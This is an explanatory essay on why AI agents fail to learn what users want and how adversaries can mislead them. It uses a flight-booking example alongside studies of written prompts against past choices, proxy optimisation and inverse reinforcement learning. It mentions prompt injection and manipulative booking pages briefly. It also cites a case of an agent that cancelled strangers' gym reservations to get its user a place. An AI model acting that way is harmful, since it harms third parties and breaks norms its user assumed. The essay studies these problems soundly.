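# Preference elicitation and adversarial environments as obstacles to deploying autonomous AI agents

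## Acting for a user among other parties

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, observing its environment and acting through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. The person it acts for is its user (economists say "principal"). Companies now offer agents that write software, file expense claims and shop. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma et al., 2025) uses air travel to show how delegating such work changes it. A traveller used to visit several sites, adjust filters, compare tickets across tabs and pay. With an agent, she types one sentence, such as "Book a flight to New York next weekend within my budget", and the agent does the rest.

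That arrangement can go wrong even when the software works. The agent may not learn enough from the sentence about what she wants, and it works on pages and in conversations controlled by other people, some of whom gain if it chooses badly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes both risks in its policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). It writes that agents act with less human oversight, which leaves more room for misreading a user's intent, and that attackers can hide instructions in the material an agent processes (prompt injection).

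### The working loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program, often called a harness, that feeds it text and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and the same cycle works for other tasks with little change. For example, a user might ask an agent for "the cheapest flight" from Melbourne to Washington.

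1. Instruction: the program puts the request into a text called the prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the tools the agent may use.
2. Reading: the model takes in the whole prompt.
3. Choice: the model produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to open a fare-comparison site.
4. Action: the program runs the tool.
5. New reading: the program adds the tool's output, here the text of the fare page, to the end of the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model.

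The model repeats this cycle of choosing an action, taking it and reading the result until it writes a message for the user. The message may report a finished booking or ask a question. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap's amount, so it asks whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

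Outside information enters this loop from two sources. The first is the user, whose wishes reach the agent through her first instruction, any answers she gives to questions and whatever the program has stored about her. She is the authority on what she wants, though she may express it badly. The second source is the agent's surroundings, which include web pages, emails, search results and messages from sellers. Strangers write most of this material for their own purposes.

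Both kinds end up in the same prompt. Codex gives the items in the initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give them. But the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it works on, and has to apply the ranking itself. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, and by then her one sentence about the cheapest flight is a very small part of the prompt.

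### A flight with one unknown

The search turns up two candidates. Flight A costs $1,400 and has a 14-hour layover. Flight B costs $1,650 and has a 3-hour layover. Suppose the user's true cost is the price plus *w* dollars for each hour of layover, where *w* is what she would pay to avoid an hour in a transit lounge. Then

- cost of A = 1,400 + 14*w*
- cost of B = 1,650 + 3*w*

B is better when 1,650 + 3*w* is less than 1,400 + 14*w*, that is, when *w* exceeds 250/11, or about $22.70. The agent does not know *w*.

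| *w* (dollars per layover hour) | True cost of A | True cost of B | Better flight | Loss from booking the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,400 | $1,650 | A | $250 |
| 10 | $1,540 | $1,680 | A | $140 |
| 40 | $1,960 | $1,770 | B | $190 |
| 60 | $2,240 | $1,830 | B | $410 |

Read literally, "the cheapest flight" means that *w* is zero and A is the right choice. Some users mean that. Others say "cheapest" because price is the first thing they think of when buying a ticket, and would be annoyed to find that theirs includes 14 hours in an airport. The word is some evidence that *w* is low, since a person in a hurry would probably have asked for the quickest flight, but it does not show whether the user's *w* is above or below $22.70.

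A preference is a user's ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Utility is a number attached to each outcome so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. In the example, it is the negative of the true cost. Preference elicitation means finding out what a user wants well enough to choose for her, by any combination of instructions, observation and questions. To choose between A and B, the agent only needs to learn whether *w* is above or below $22.70, not its exact value. A third flight would add more thresholds, so the agent might have to learn more about *w*.

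An adversary is a party that gains by making the agent act against its user's interests. This includes both a thief who wants the user's card number and a booking site that earns a larger commission on A and presents A misleadingly to a user with a *w* of 40. Security researchers usually describe an attacker by its goals, capabilities and knowledge, as in a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST that the OECD summarises. The booking site's goal is the commission, its capability is control over one page that the agent reads, and it might know that agents of this kind sort by price.

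Authority is the set of actions an agent may take, and the accounts and funds it may use, without further approval. (OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses "authority level" differently, to rank instructions by their source when they conflict.) In Anthropic's products, the user chooses whether to always allow each action, require approval for it, or block it. She might let the agent read her calendar freely but require approval before it sends anyone an invitation. An agent that gets *w* wrong produces a poor shortlist if it has authority only to search, but buys a poor ticket if it also has authority to pay.

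### Why an agent may fail to recover what the user wants

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) take an economist's view of the problem, leaving the engineering aside to ask what a capable agent should do. They write that its designers must both elicit the user's preferences and make sure that the agent honours them. Elicitation can fail because the user is unable to specify her preferences fully or consistently, which they call articulation limits. It can also fail because the agent misinterprets what she did specify, through a bad inference or a fabrication, which they call synthesis limits.

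*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses the Netflix catalogue to illustrate how hard it is for people to articulate their preferences. A person might well be able to rank any two films, but nobody will rank all of them for a machine. A list of 1,000 titles contains 499,500 pairs, and even an efficient sorting procedure would need about 8,500 answers. The paper compares this difficulty to one that economists know from contracts. Just as two firms cannot write down in advance what each must do in every eventuality, a user cannot write down which option she would prefer in every situation her agent might meet.

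In the flight example, a user who has never thought about the price of an hour in transit runs into an articulation limit. If she writes "cheapest, but I have a meeting the morning I land and can't arrive wrecked", and the agent still books A, the fault lies in the synthesis. Better reading helps with the second problem, but it can't recover *w* from the words "the cheapest flight" because they don't include it.

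How much a user has to tell an agent depends on the kind of decision, which Shahidi and colleagues illustrate by contrasting selling a house with buying one. The seller wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent needs to understand only the trade-off between money and time. The buyer may care about location, commute, schools, safety, layout, style, age, price, resale value and dozens of other things. When preferences have this many dimensions, small errors in reporting them can propagate, so Shahidi and colleagues expect the number of dimensions to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents. This forecast comes from theory, and the chapter includes no adoption data to test it.

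By this measure, the flight example resembles the seller's task, because the user has only one trade-off to convey. It is measured in dollars per hour rather than the seller's dollars per week, and a three-word request still doesn't specify it. A real booking is closer to the buyer's task, since the user may also care about departure times, baggage, refund terms and avoiding a particular airline. Even when a user has few preferences to convey, other people's interests can conflict with them. The seller's agent can easily learn what its user wants, but it must then deal with a buyer who wants to pay less.

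Shahidi and colleagues treat that exposure as a separate design problem. They say an agent must resist manipulation, and they expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents take on more of the market, much as website owners learned to game search rankings. They add that an agent must learn when to act alone and when to defer to its user. It has no good basis for that decision if it cannot tell whether it has understood the user or whether someone is misleading it.

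Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, objects that researchers often compare agents with a nearly omniscient ideal instead of with the humans they would assist or replace. When an agent fails to infer a preference, he argues, the reason is often that the user's own understanding is imprecise, latent or still changing, and the agent may do more good by helping her work out what she wants. This is fair, and it fits the user who discovers her *w* only when she sees a 14-hour layover listed. But it applies much better to an agent that presents options than to one that buys, because a user comparing A and B can still change her mind for free. Rothschild makes the same distinction, saying that the complexity and the consequences of a mismatch rise substantially when an agent can complete the transaction.

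### An old bottleneck

Researchers encountered the elicitation problem long before language models. In the late 1980s they began to imagine software that would cooperate with its user like an assistant instead of waiting for clicks, and by the late 1990s they had prototypes that handled email and arranged schedules. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025) describes the "standard model" that grew out of this work, in which people delegate their preferences to an agent that acts rationally on them in some environment. The model was never widely adopted, and the paper lists "the preference elicitation bottleneck" first among the reasons, before weak language interfaces, slow hardware and tools that did not suit working programmers.

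In their example, a human assistant booking a flight from London to Delhi would see that a nine-hour stopover in Moscow is not worth a saving of £10. The early software lacked this background knowledge, and no user could type all of it in. Taking the stopover makes sense only for someone whose *w*, defined above, is below about £1.11 an hour.

Some early projects avoided the difficulty by choosing a task that required eliciting almost nothing from the user. USC Viterbi's *To buy, or not to buy?* (2003) describes a program that predicted airfares. The researchers hoped to follow it with a web agent that would find tickets at the best price on request. On one flight they studied, the fare varied by more than $2,000 depending on the date of purchase. Because the program was timing the purchase of a given ticket, price could stand in for all of the user's preferences.

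The older research also addressed self-interested parties. Researchers designed negotiation protocols with mathematical guarantees of fairness, so that an agent running on a faster processor, for example, could not use that advantage against another. These guarantees hold only among agents that follow the protocol, so they don't help an agent reading an ordinary travel site, where there is no such protocol.

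Wooldridge and colleagues think that language models go "a long way" towards removing the elicitation bottleneck. Three of the five authors work for Fetch.ai, which builds an agent platform, so they have a stake in the claim, but it holds for the Moscow stopover. A current model can use general knowledge about travel to reject £1.11 an hour as absurd for most people. Such knowledge narrows the range but doesn't settle the choice, because $15 and $30 an hour are both ordinary values of *w* and call for different flights.

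### Three causes of a bad purchase

Suppose the user's *w* is 40 and the agent books A, which leaves her $190 worse off. The agent may have lacked the skill to operate the airline's site and never seen B. It may have misunderstood what she wants by taking "cheapest" at face value. Or someone may have interfered, for instance with a page that falsely lists B as sold out. The purchase looks the same in all three cases, and one way to distinguish them is to ask what would have changed it. If the agent would still book A given the true *w* and honest pages, it lacks skill. If the true *w* alone would correct the choice, the problem was elicitation. If honest pages alone would correct it, the problem was interference.

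Agents do sometimes fail for lack of skill. In the trials behind Bain & Company's *Is the airline industry ready for agent-led bookings?*, browser agents regularly stalled on date pickers and fare selectors, looping for 10 to 20 minutes before they gave up and went to a travel agency or comparison site. Better models and friendlier websites should reduce this problem. PPC Land's *Why your AI agent can't book flights yet* (2026) covers an analysis by Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin, who also co-wrote the Shahidi chapter, in which an open-source agent completed a flight-booking demonstration on Google Flights. They argue that platform restrictions and unclear law now hold such agents back more than limited technical ability does.

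A competent agent can still misunderstand what the user wants, and someone else can still interfere with its work. These risks are not entirely separate from skill, since a better model also misunderstands less. But Anthropic expects both risks to grow as agents become more capable and businesses trust them with more consequential actions.

The two also have different effects across many agents. Hadfield and Koh point out that if agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, and no single consumer affects market prices, then prices still reflect what people want, even though individual users get the wrong goods. Manipulation by a third party can break that condition by pushing many agents in the same direction. A shared misreading can break it too. If every agent takes "cheapest" to mean the lowest fare, their errors all favour flights like A, and an airline that notices has a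 reason to sell more of them.

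## What users leave out of their instructions

"Book the cheapest flight" is an underspecified task, meaning that several outcomes fit the instruction but the user values them differently. Almost all short requests and most long ones are underspecified. Users leave out details for different reasons, which affect whether an agent can fill them in.

Some norms are so widely shared that users don't think to state them. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend pours a cup from the pot or buys one from a shop. She doesn't bring raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, although the request rules out neither. Agents sometimes break such norms. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) mentions an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

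Users also leave out cases they did not foresee. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a one-week market for 69 of its employees, in which Claude agents bought and sold the employees' belongings without checking back with them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one participant's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Claude had interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes beforehand, and hardly anyone would think to list in such an interview the belongings they don't want a second of.

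An omission is harder to fix when it involves a trade-off the user has never put into words, even to herself. The flight buyer's *w*, her price for avoiding an hour of layover, can be such a trade-off. Some preferences take shape only when the user compares options or talks about them. Earlier studies cited in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) found that people often struggle to say precisely what they want from an AI system, even for small, well-defined tasks.

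### Written instructions against past choices

The example of the traveller from Melbourne who asks for the cheapest flight and gets a very long layover comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026). Ellis and Huang used a simpler setting, choices between lotteries, to measure how much a written instruction conveys. They compared a user's stated preference, which is what she says she wants (here in a written prompt), with her revealed preference, which is what her choices imply she wants.

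Their analysis covers 267 adults in the United States, whom they recruited online between February and April 2026. The experiment had these steps:

1. Each subject chose between two lotteries 13 times, with summary figures such as the average payment on the screen.
2. The subject spent at least a minute writing a prompt to tell an AI agent how to choose for her. She could look back at her 13 choices while she wrote.
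3. She decided which of the two, her choices or her prompt, an agent should receive when it acted for her.
4. She made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use them to score the agents.

The researchers then set up two agents on Claude Opus 4.5 for each subject. One received the 13 earlier choices and the other received only the prompt. The match rate is the share of the 13 new choices that an agent predicted correctly. Subjects had a financial reason to write good prompts because an agent's decision could determine their bonus.

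| What the prediction used | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Guessing at random would give 50%. The difference between 71% and 74% is statistically significant and appears in both easy and difficult questions. Two observed choices matched the written prompt if they came from informative questions. Choices from two easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payment, did worse than the prompt.

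English seems able to convey nearly all the useful information in the subjects' choices, but the subjects mostly failed to write it down. Given the same choices and instructions, Claude wrote prompts that closed most of the gap. Its prompts averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the subjects' own, and used words such as "expected" and "value" far more often. The replication with GPT-5.4 complicates this a little, because that model's own prompts reached only 71%, no better than the human ones, though it reached 74% when it read Claude's prompts. Ellis and Huang also report that agents agreed more when a subject's prompt resembled Claude's, but similarity explained only about 2% of the variation in agreement.

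Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better than the prompt for 46% of subjects, the prompt worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The results depended heavily on whether a subject's choices fitted expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For example, the theory implies that someone who prefers a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one should also prefer a 25% chance of the smaller prize to a 20% chance of the larger one, because both chances have been divided by four. Many people switch to the larger prize in the second case. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such departures from the theory per subject. The two agents did about equally well for subjects with none. Each additional departure was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the match rate from prompts and 2.6 points in the match rate from choices.

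They suggest that people who depart from the theory have preferences with more dimensions, which are harder to describe but still show up in choices. To convey her preferences, such a person would have to explain how she weighs probabilities as well as how she values money, which few people could do in 239 characters.

The subjects were also poor judges of which source served them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that went on to do better, which is not significantly different from chance. Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistake was in their expectations. Those who chose the prompt believed on average that it was more accurate, but it was less accurate. The sample of just under 200 untied subjects is too small to rule out slight skill, but the result gives little support for letting users choose the method.

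### How much three points shows

Three percentage points over 13 questions is less than half a question per person. Users wouldn't notice an improvement that small in a shopping agent.

The three-point gap between prompts and choices looks larger when compared with the improvement that was possible. An agent that knew nothing about the subject already reached 65%. The subject's prompt added six points and her choices added nine, so the prompt provided about two-thirds of the improvement that the choices did. There may not have been much more to gain, because people often choose differently when they face the same lottery twice, and the fitted economic model reached only 75%. On this reading, the prompts lost a substantial part of the little that could be learned about a person.

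The number could be too high or too low for flights or houses. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and two differed from earlier questions only in having stakes ten times as high. Past choices are most useful when the new choices are this similar. A user's bookings of short domestic flights reveal very little about how she feels about 14 hours in an airport. On the other hand, the subjects had just made 13 relevant choices, could consult them, and were paid for writing a clear prompt. Someone typing a request into a travel app has none of these advantages. Lotteries also consist only of amounts and probabilities, and Ellis and Huang suggest further research on choices with more dimensions.

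The experiment is better evidence that articulation limits exist than of how large they are. It also suggests that a few well-chosen observations can replace a fair amount of writing. How an agent should make inferences from behaviour, and where those inferences go wrong, is a separate problem. Even the two models handled conflicting evidence differently. When the agents disagreed, Claude, given both sources, sided with the prompt 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

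### Same goal, different instructions

Ellis and Huang's subjects wanted different things. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) gave all participants the same aim to isolate the effect of the instructions, so tastes and attitudes to risk should not have mattered. Each participant wrote two prompts for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, one for the buyer's side and one for the seller's. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal would leave $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more the larger the share their agents secured.

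Outcomes still varied at least as much as in negotiations between humans over the same car, and they varied systematically with the person who had written the prompt. Participants' characteristics accounted for about 17% of the variation, and a numerical representation of the prompts' text accounted for 63%. Participants could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their prompts, so practice with feedback did not equalize their results.

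*Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's objective "machine fluency". The agents had no information about their users' gender or personality, yet both helped to predict how well the agents did, presumably because they influenced what people wrote. Like Hadfield and Koh, Imas and colleagues compare the prompt to what economists call an incomplete contract. The comparison implies that users who write poor instructions may repeatedly get worse deals than other people using the same software.

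In Anthropic's staff market, however, some employees told their agents to bargain hard and others asked for friendliness, and aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices once Anthropic accounted for users' asking prices. They also did not make sales more likely or purchases cheaper. The agents were not ignoring their instructions, since one haggled throughout in the voice of a dejected cowboy, as its user had requested. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12. Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found that better models made little difference.

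The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's participants did not write their own prompts. Claude interviewed them about prices, wanted items and style, and their answers went into a prompt in a common format, which probably removed much of the variation in prompt-writing skill. The content of the instructions still affected the outcome in that market, although their tone did not. Aggressive sellers named asking prices about $26 higher, and their items sold for roughly $6 more. The Anthropic sample was also small and consisted of colleagues trading household items, so it provides little evidence about hard bargaining between strangers.

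### What happens when an agent optimises

A missing preference does little harm if the agent doesn't search much. Suppose an agent stops at flights A and B and picks A for its $1,400 fare. For a user whose *w* is $40, A is $190 worse than B. A more thorough agent searches another hundred sites and picks flight C, which has a fare of $1,390 and a 27-hour layover. C has the lowest fare, but its true cost to her is 1,390 + 27 × 40, or $2,470, which is $700 worse than B. The extra searching lowered her fare by $10 but more than tripled her loss.

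*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, the user cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The agent receives a proxy, a stand-in objective that includes only some of these attributes. All the attributes share a resource constraint, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can, and the proxy is its only connection to what the user wants.

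If this process converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the process would not yet have converged.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares may add up to at most 100. The first two are easier to measure, so the designers put only those in the proxy. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero.

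| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the site had been neglecting revenue and engagement. Then the true value falls below its starting level while the proxy keeps improving, so anyone watching only the proxy would miss the decline.

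An attribute can fall to its minimum without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need stronger assumptions to show that optimisation can leave the user worse off by any amount, whichever attributes the proxy includes. They assume that the state of the world becomes either impossible or undesirable if pushed far enough in any direction, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

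A flight purchase meets the weaker assumptions only roughly and the stronger ones hardly at all. The agent picks once from a finite list, so the worst it can do is book the worst itinerary on sale. But price and comfort compete. An airline that charged more for a longer layover would sell few tickets, so the cheapest fares tend to come with something unpleasant, and an agent that searches only on price will select those fares. If the shortest itinerary were also the cheapest, leaving out *w* would not harm the user.

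The same paper considers two ways of relaxing the assumptions. If the agent keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the agent would have to identify those attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede is difficult. Alternatively, the user can periodically inspect the results and revise the objective to include whatever she currently cares about most. This provably helps if the agent moves in small steps and doesn't waste resources. But buying a non-refundable ticket is one large step, and the user can't undo it by revising the objective afterward.

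### When there are many traits to convey

A wider search also disappoints when the agent's description of the user's preferences is complete but slightly wrong in every part. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, models this for dating platforms where software imitations of people assess one another, and applies the same model to hiring and to a family that describes its ideal home to an AI system.

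Liang represents each person as a point with *k* coordinates, one for each trait. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and everyone else is spread evenly through it. She wants the nearest match. An AI clone is a copy of a person's point with normally distributed random error added to every trait, and the platform compares her clone with the candidates' clones. She can instead meet a few people in person and choose the nearest without error.

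Her first result is that some finite number of meetings beats the platform, however many candidates the platform searches. At best, the platform finds a candidate whose clone exactly matches the searcher's. Even then, the expected true distance between the two people stays above zero, because errors in the clones can cancel out a real difference between the people. With a single trait and a typical error of 0.05, it takes 17 meetings to beat the platform.

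Liang's second result is that when *k* is large enough, two meetings are enough to beat the platform. In a ball with many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the surface, so nearly everyone is about equally far from the searcher. The expected distance to one random person is *k*/(*k* + 1). Meeting a second person and keeping the nearer one reduces this by *k*/((2*k* + 1)(*k* + 1)), or roughly 1/(2*k*). As *k* grows, the platform's advantage over a random match shrinks faster than this reduction does. In her simulation, with 10,000 candidates and an error variance of 0.05 per trait, two meetings began to do better than the platform at about 150 traits.

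The result is striking, but the margin is tiny. At 150 traits, the formulas give an expected distance of 0.993 after one meeting and 0.990 after two. Two meetings do better because the platform has become almost useless, though the meetings are of little use too.

The result also depends on how the errors scale. Because the ball keeps the same radius, the true difference between two people on any one trait shrinks as the number of traits grows. At 150 traits it is typically about 0.08, while a clone's typical error on that trait is still about 0.22, so the clones consist mostly of error. If errors shrank in proportion to the differences and were small enough, an unlimited platform would keep its advantage over two meetings. Liang shows that for any fixed number of traits, the platform's best match approaches a perfect one as the errors vanish. More accurate descriptions continue to improve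 matches after a larger search has stopped doing so.

She also notes that the theorem has practical force only if many traits matter and they can't be predicted from one another. It matters less for someone who just needs three bedrooms near a particular school than for someone who will know the right house when she walks in. The theorem also assumes that people judge options without error, which is optimistic. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes an experiment by Manning, Rusak and Horton in which people wrote a few paragraphs about the job they wanted and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, they tired and their rankings became unstable. With long lists, an AI system working from the written descriptions did better than standard questionnaires. A user who can judge two houses perfectly may judge the sixtieth badly, so an agent can still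 help her with a long list even if its description of her taste is imperfect.

In an extension, Liang gives the platform better data about one group of candidates than the other. The platform then chooses from the better-documented group more than half the time, even though the two groups are equally suitable, and the imbalance grows with the number of traits. An agent searching for a home could similarly favour sellers with fuller listings.

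### What common sense can fill in

Requests between people are just as incomplete, yet assistants, waiters and travel agents mostly get them right. Schneier and Raghavan write that a competent person usually has enough context to make a reasonable guess or else knows to ask. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people live, so they can make many of the same guesses.

The reply is right about a large class of omissions, and Ellis and Huang's figures give a rough idea of how large. In their experiment, an agent that knew nothing about a subject beat random guessing by 15 points, using only general knowledge of lotteries and of the people who choose between them. Giving the agent the subject's own prompt added only six more points.

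Guessing what users leave out works best for shared norms, because the right guess is the same for nearly every user. Nobody wants raw beans, for example. But knowing a norm doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it. A current model could surely explain why one shouldn't cancel strangers' gym bookings, but the agent in that case was pursuing a place in the class, and the strangers' bookings were an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. Norms also vary between groups. Schneier and Raghavan observe that misunderstandings become more likely the more two people differ in age, culture and background, and a model that guesses for the average user will guess worse for people far from the average.

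Common sense helps much less with individual trade-offs. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that 60% of the travellers who ask for "the cheapest flight" have a *w* of $10 and 40% have a *w* of $40. (Real travellers would be spread more evenly, but the argument is the same.) Booking flight A for all of them would cost the second group $190 each, an average of $76 per traveller, while booking B for all of them would cost the first group $140 each, an average of $84. So A is the better guess, but even a model with perfect knowledge of travellers in general would still cost them $76 on average. More reasoning can't reduce that figure, because both groups typed the same words. The model needs evidence about the individual traveller, such as what she booked last time.

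## Inferring preferences from behaviour

A user's past bookings are evidence about her *w* even if she has never put it into words. Suppose she paid $120 more last year for a flight with four fewer hours of layover. If she paid it to shorten her layover and chose correctly, four hours were worth at least $120 to her, so her *w* is at least $30. Flight A then costs her 11*w* − 250 more than flight B once her time is included, or at least $80, so the agent should book B.

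Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell defined it in 2000 as working out which reward function someone's behaviour optimises from measurements of that behaviour over time. A reward function is like a utility function for behaviour with several steps. It gives each step a number, and the person tries to make the total large.

### Updating on a choice

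People sometimes misread fare pages or book in a hurry, so one booking doesn't prove what they prefer. A careful agent would treat it only as evidence.

1. Candidates: the agent lists the utility functions the user might have and gives each a probability. Take the two groups of travellers from the previous section, with a 60% chance that *w* is $10 and a 40% chance that it is $40.
2. Choice model: the agent assumes a rule for how a person with a given utility function chooses.
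3. Update: after each observed choice, the agent multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is Bayes' rule.

The standard choice model is the noisy-choice formula, in which U is the utility of an option:

P(user picks option *i*) = exp(β U*i*) / Σ*j* exp(β U*j*)

β measures how reliably the user picks what is best for her. If β is zero, she picks every option equally often, so her choices are no evidence of what she prefers. As β grows, she comes closer to always picking the best option. In between, she is more likely in this model to make a mistake when two options are close in value, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

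When β is 0.02 per dollar, the formula gives last year's choice a probability of 69% for a user with a *w* of 40, for whom it was better by $40. For a user with a *w* of 10, it was worse by $80, and its probability is 17%. Observing the choice raises the probability that *w* is 40 from 40% to 73%. Other values of β give very different results.

| β (per dollar) | Probability of last year's choice if *w* = 10 | Probability of last year's choice if *w* = 40 | Chance afterwards that *w* = 40 |
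|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.005 | 40% | 55% | 48% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 69% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 98% | 99.9% |

At 73%, the expected loss is $139 for booking A and $37 for booking B. Based on travellers in general, A was the better choice, but a single old booking is enough to reverse that. A second old booking of the same kind would raise the probability from 73% to 92%.

### One booking, two explanations

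Suppose last year's flight was also with the airline whose points the user collects. If her *w* is only 10 but flying with that airline is worth $100 to her, the more expensive flight was still better for her by $20. The noisy-choice formula gives her booking a probability of 60%, close to the 69% for a user with a *w* of 40 and no airline loyalty, so the agent cannot tell from the booking which of these users it has. This matters if neither A nor B is with her airline. An agent that has inferred a *w* of 40 will book B, but A is $140 better for the loyal user.

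If a traveller's preferred airline always has the shorter layover, more bookings won't show whether she is choosing the airline or the layover. The agent would need to see a choice that separates the two, such as a long layover with her airline against a short one with another, or hear her explain her choice. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) introduced a flight-booking task that later researchers adapted. Its agent updates its estimate of a user's preferences based on what she says when asking for a flight. It represents those preferences as weights on features such as carrier and price, so a remark about either could shift the matching weight.

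Ambiguity of this kind is often harmless. An agent that can't tell whether *w* is 30 or 60 should book B in either case.

### What no amount of behaviour can settle

Even unlimited observation of behaviour leaves some ambiguity about preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that Ng and Russell's method constrains the reward function, but that many functions generally satisfy the constraints. One is a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal.

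Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the user's reward function remains if the agent has infinite data and the right choice model. If the user always acts optimally, the agent can't distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions optimal in every situation. If she follows the noisy-choice formula with a known β, two kinds of change to her reward function would leave her behaviour the same.

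The first, potential shaping, adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number and γ is the user's discount factor. Without discounting, this is like paying a traveller $50 when she reaches a stopover and taking it back when she leaves, so the best trip stays the same.

The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a user's bookings at one airport show that a tight connection, which travellers miss 10% of the time, is worth $50 to her on average. She may value making it at $100 and missing it at −$400, or making it at $60 and missing it at −$40, since both average $50. At another airport, where travellers miss 30% of such connections, the average is −$50 for the first pair of values and $30 for the second. The agent should avoid the connection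 there if she holds the first pair and book it if she holds the second, but it can't infer which pair she holds from her bookings at the first airport.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can assign that action any average value in the new one. The theorem requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out, as they do for a missed connection. Observing the user in several environments reduces the ambiguity, and so does combining data sources that are ambiguous in different ways.

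A user who makes mistakes can reveal more about her preferences than one who doesn't. A perfect chooser who always pays $120 to avoid four layover hours shows only that her *w* is at least 30. A noisy chooser who pays it 69% of the time has a *w* of 40 if β is 0.02, but 50 if β is 0.01, so the agent has to know how noisy her choices are to infer *w*.

A more basic result concerns where that knowledge could come from. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is the process that turns her reward function into behaviour, biases included. It shows that even if the observing agent knows her behaviour perfectly, every reward function fits that behaviour when paired with some planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour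 from every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual scientific response, also fails, because some of the simplest pairs of wishes and planner are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, she wants whatever she does at each moment, so she never errs. A third reverses both her wishes and her planner, so that the user who paid to avoid the layover loves layovers and always picks what she likes least. Any realistic account of a person has a reversed version of about the same complexity. The argument relies on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, but it would be strange if the choice of language made the inference work.

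A booking agent will not conclude that a user who flies often loves airports, because its designers assume that people mostly choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this assumption is normative and cannot be derived or tested from behaviour alone. They note that people often agree about when others are being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions and that a designer might be able to write them down.

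### When the model of the user is wrong

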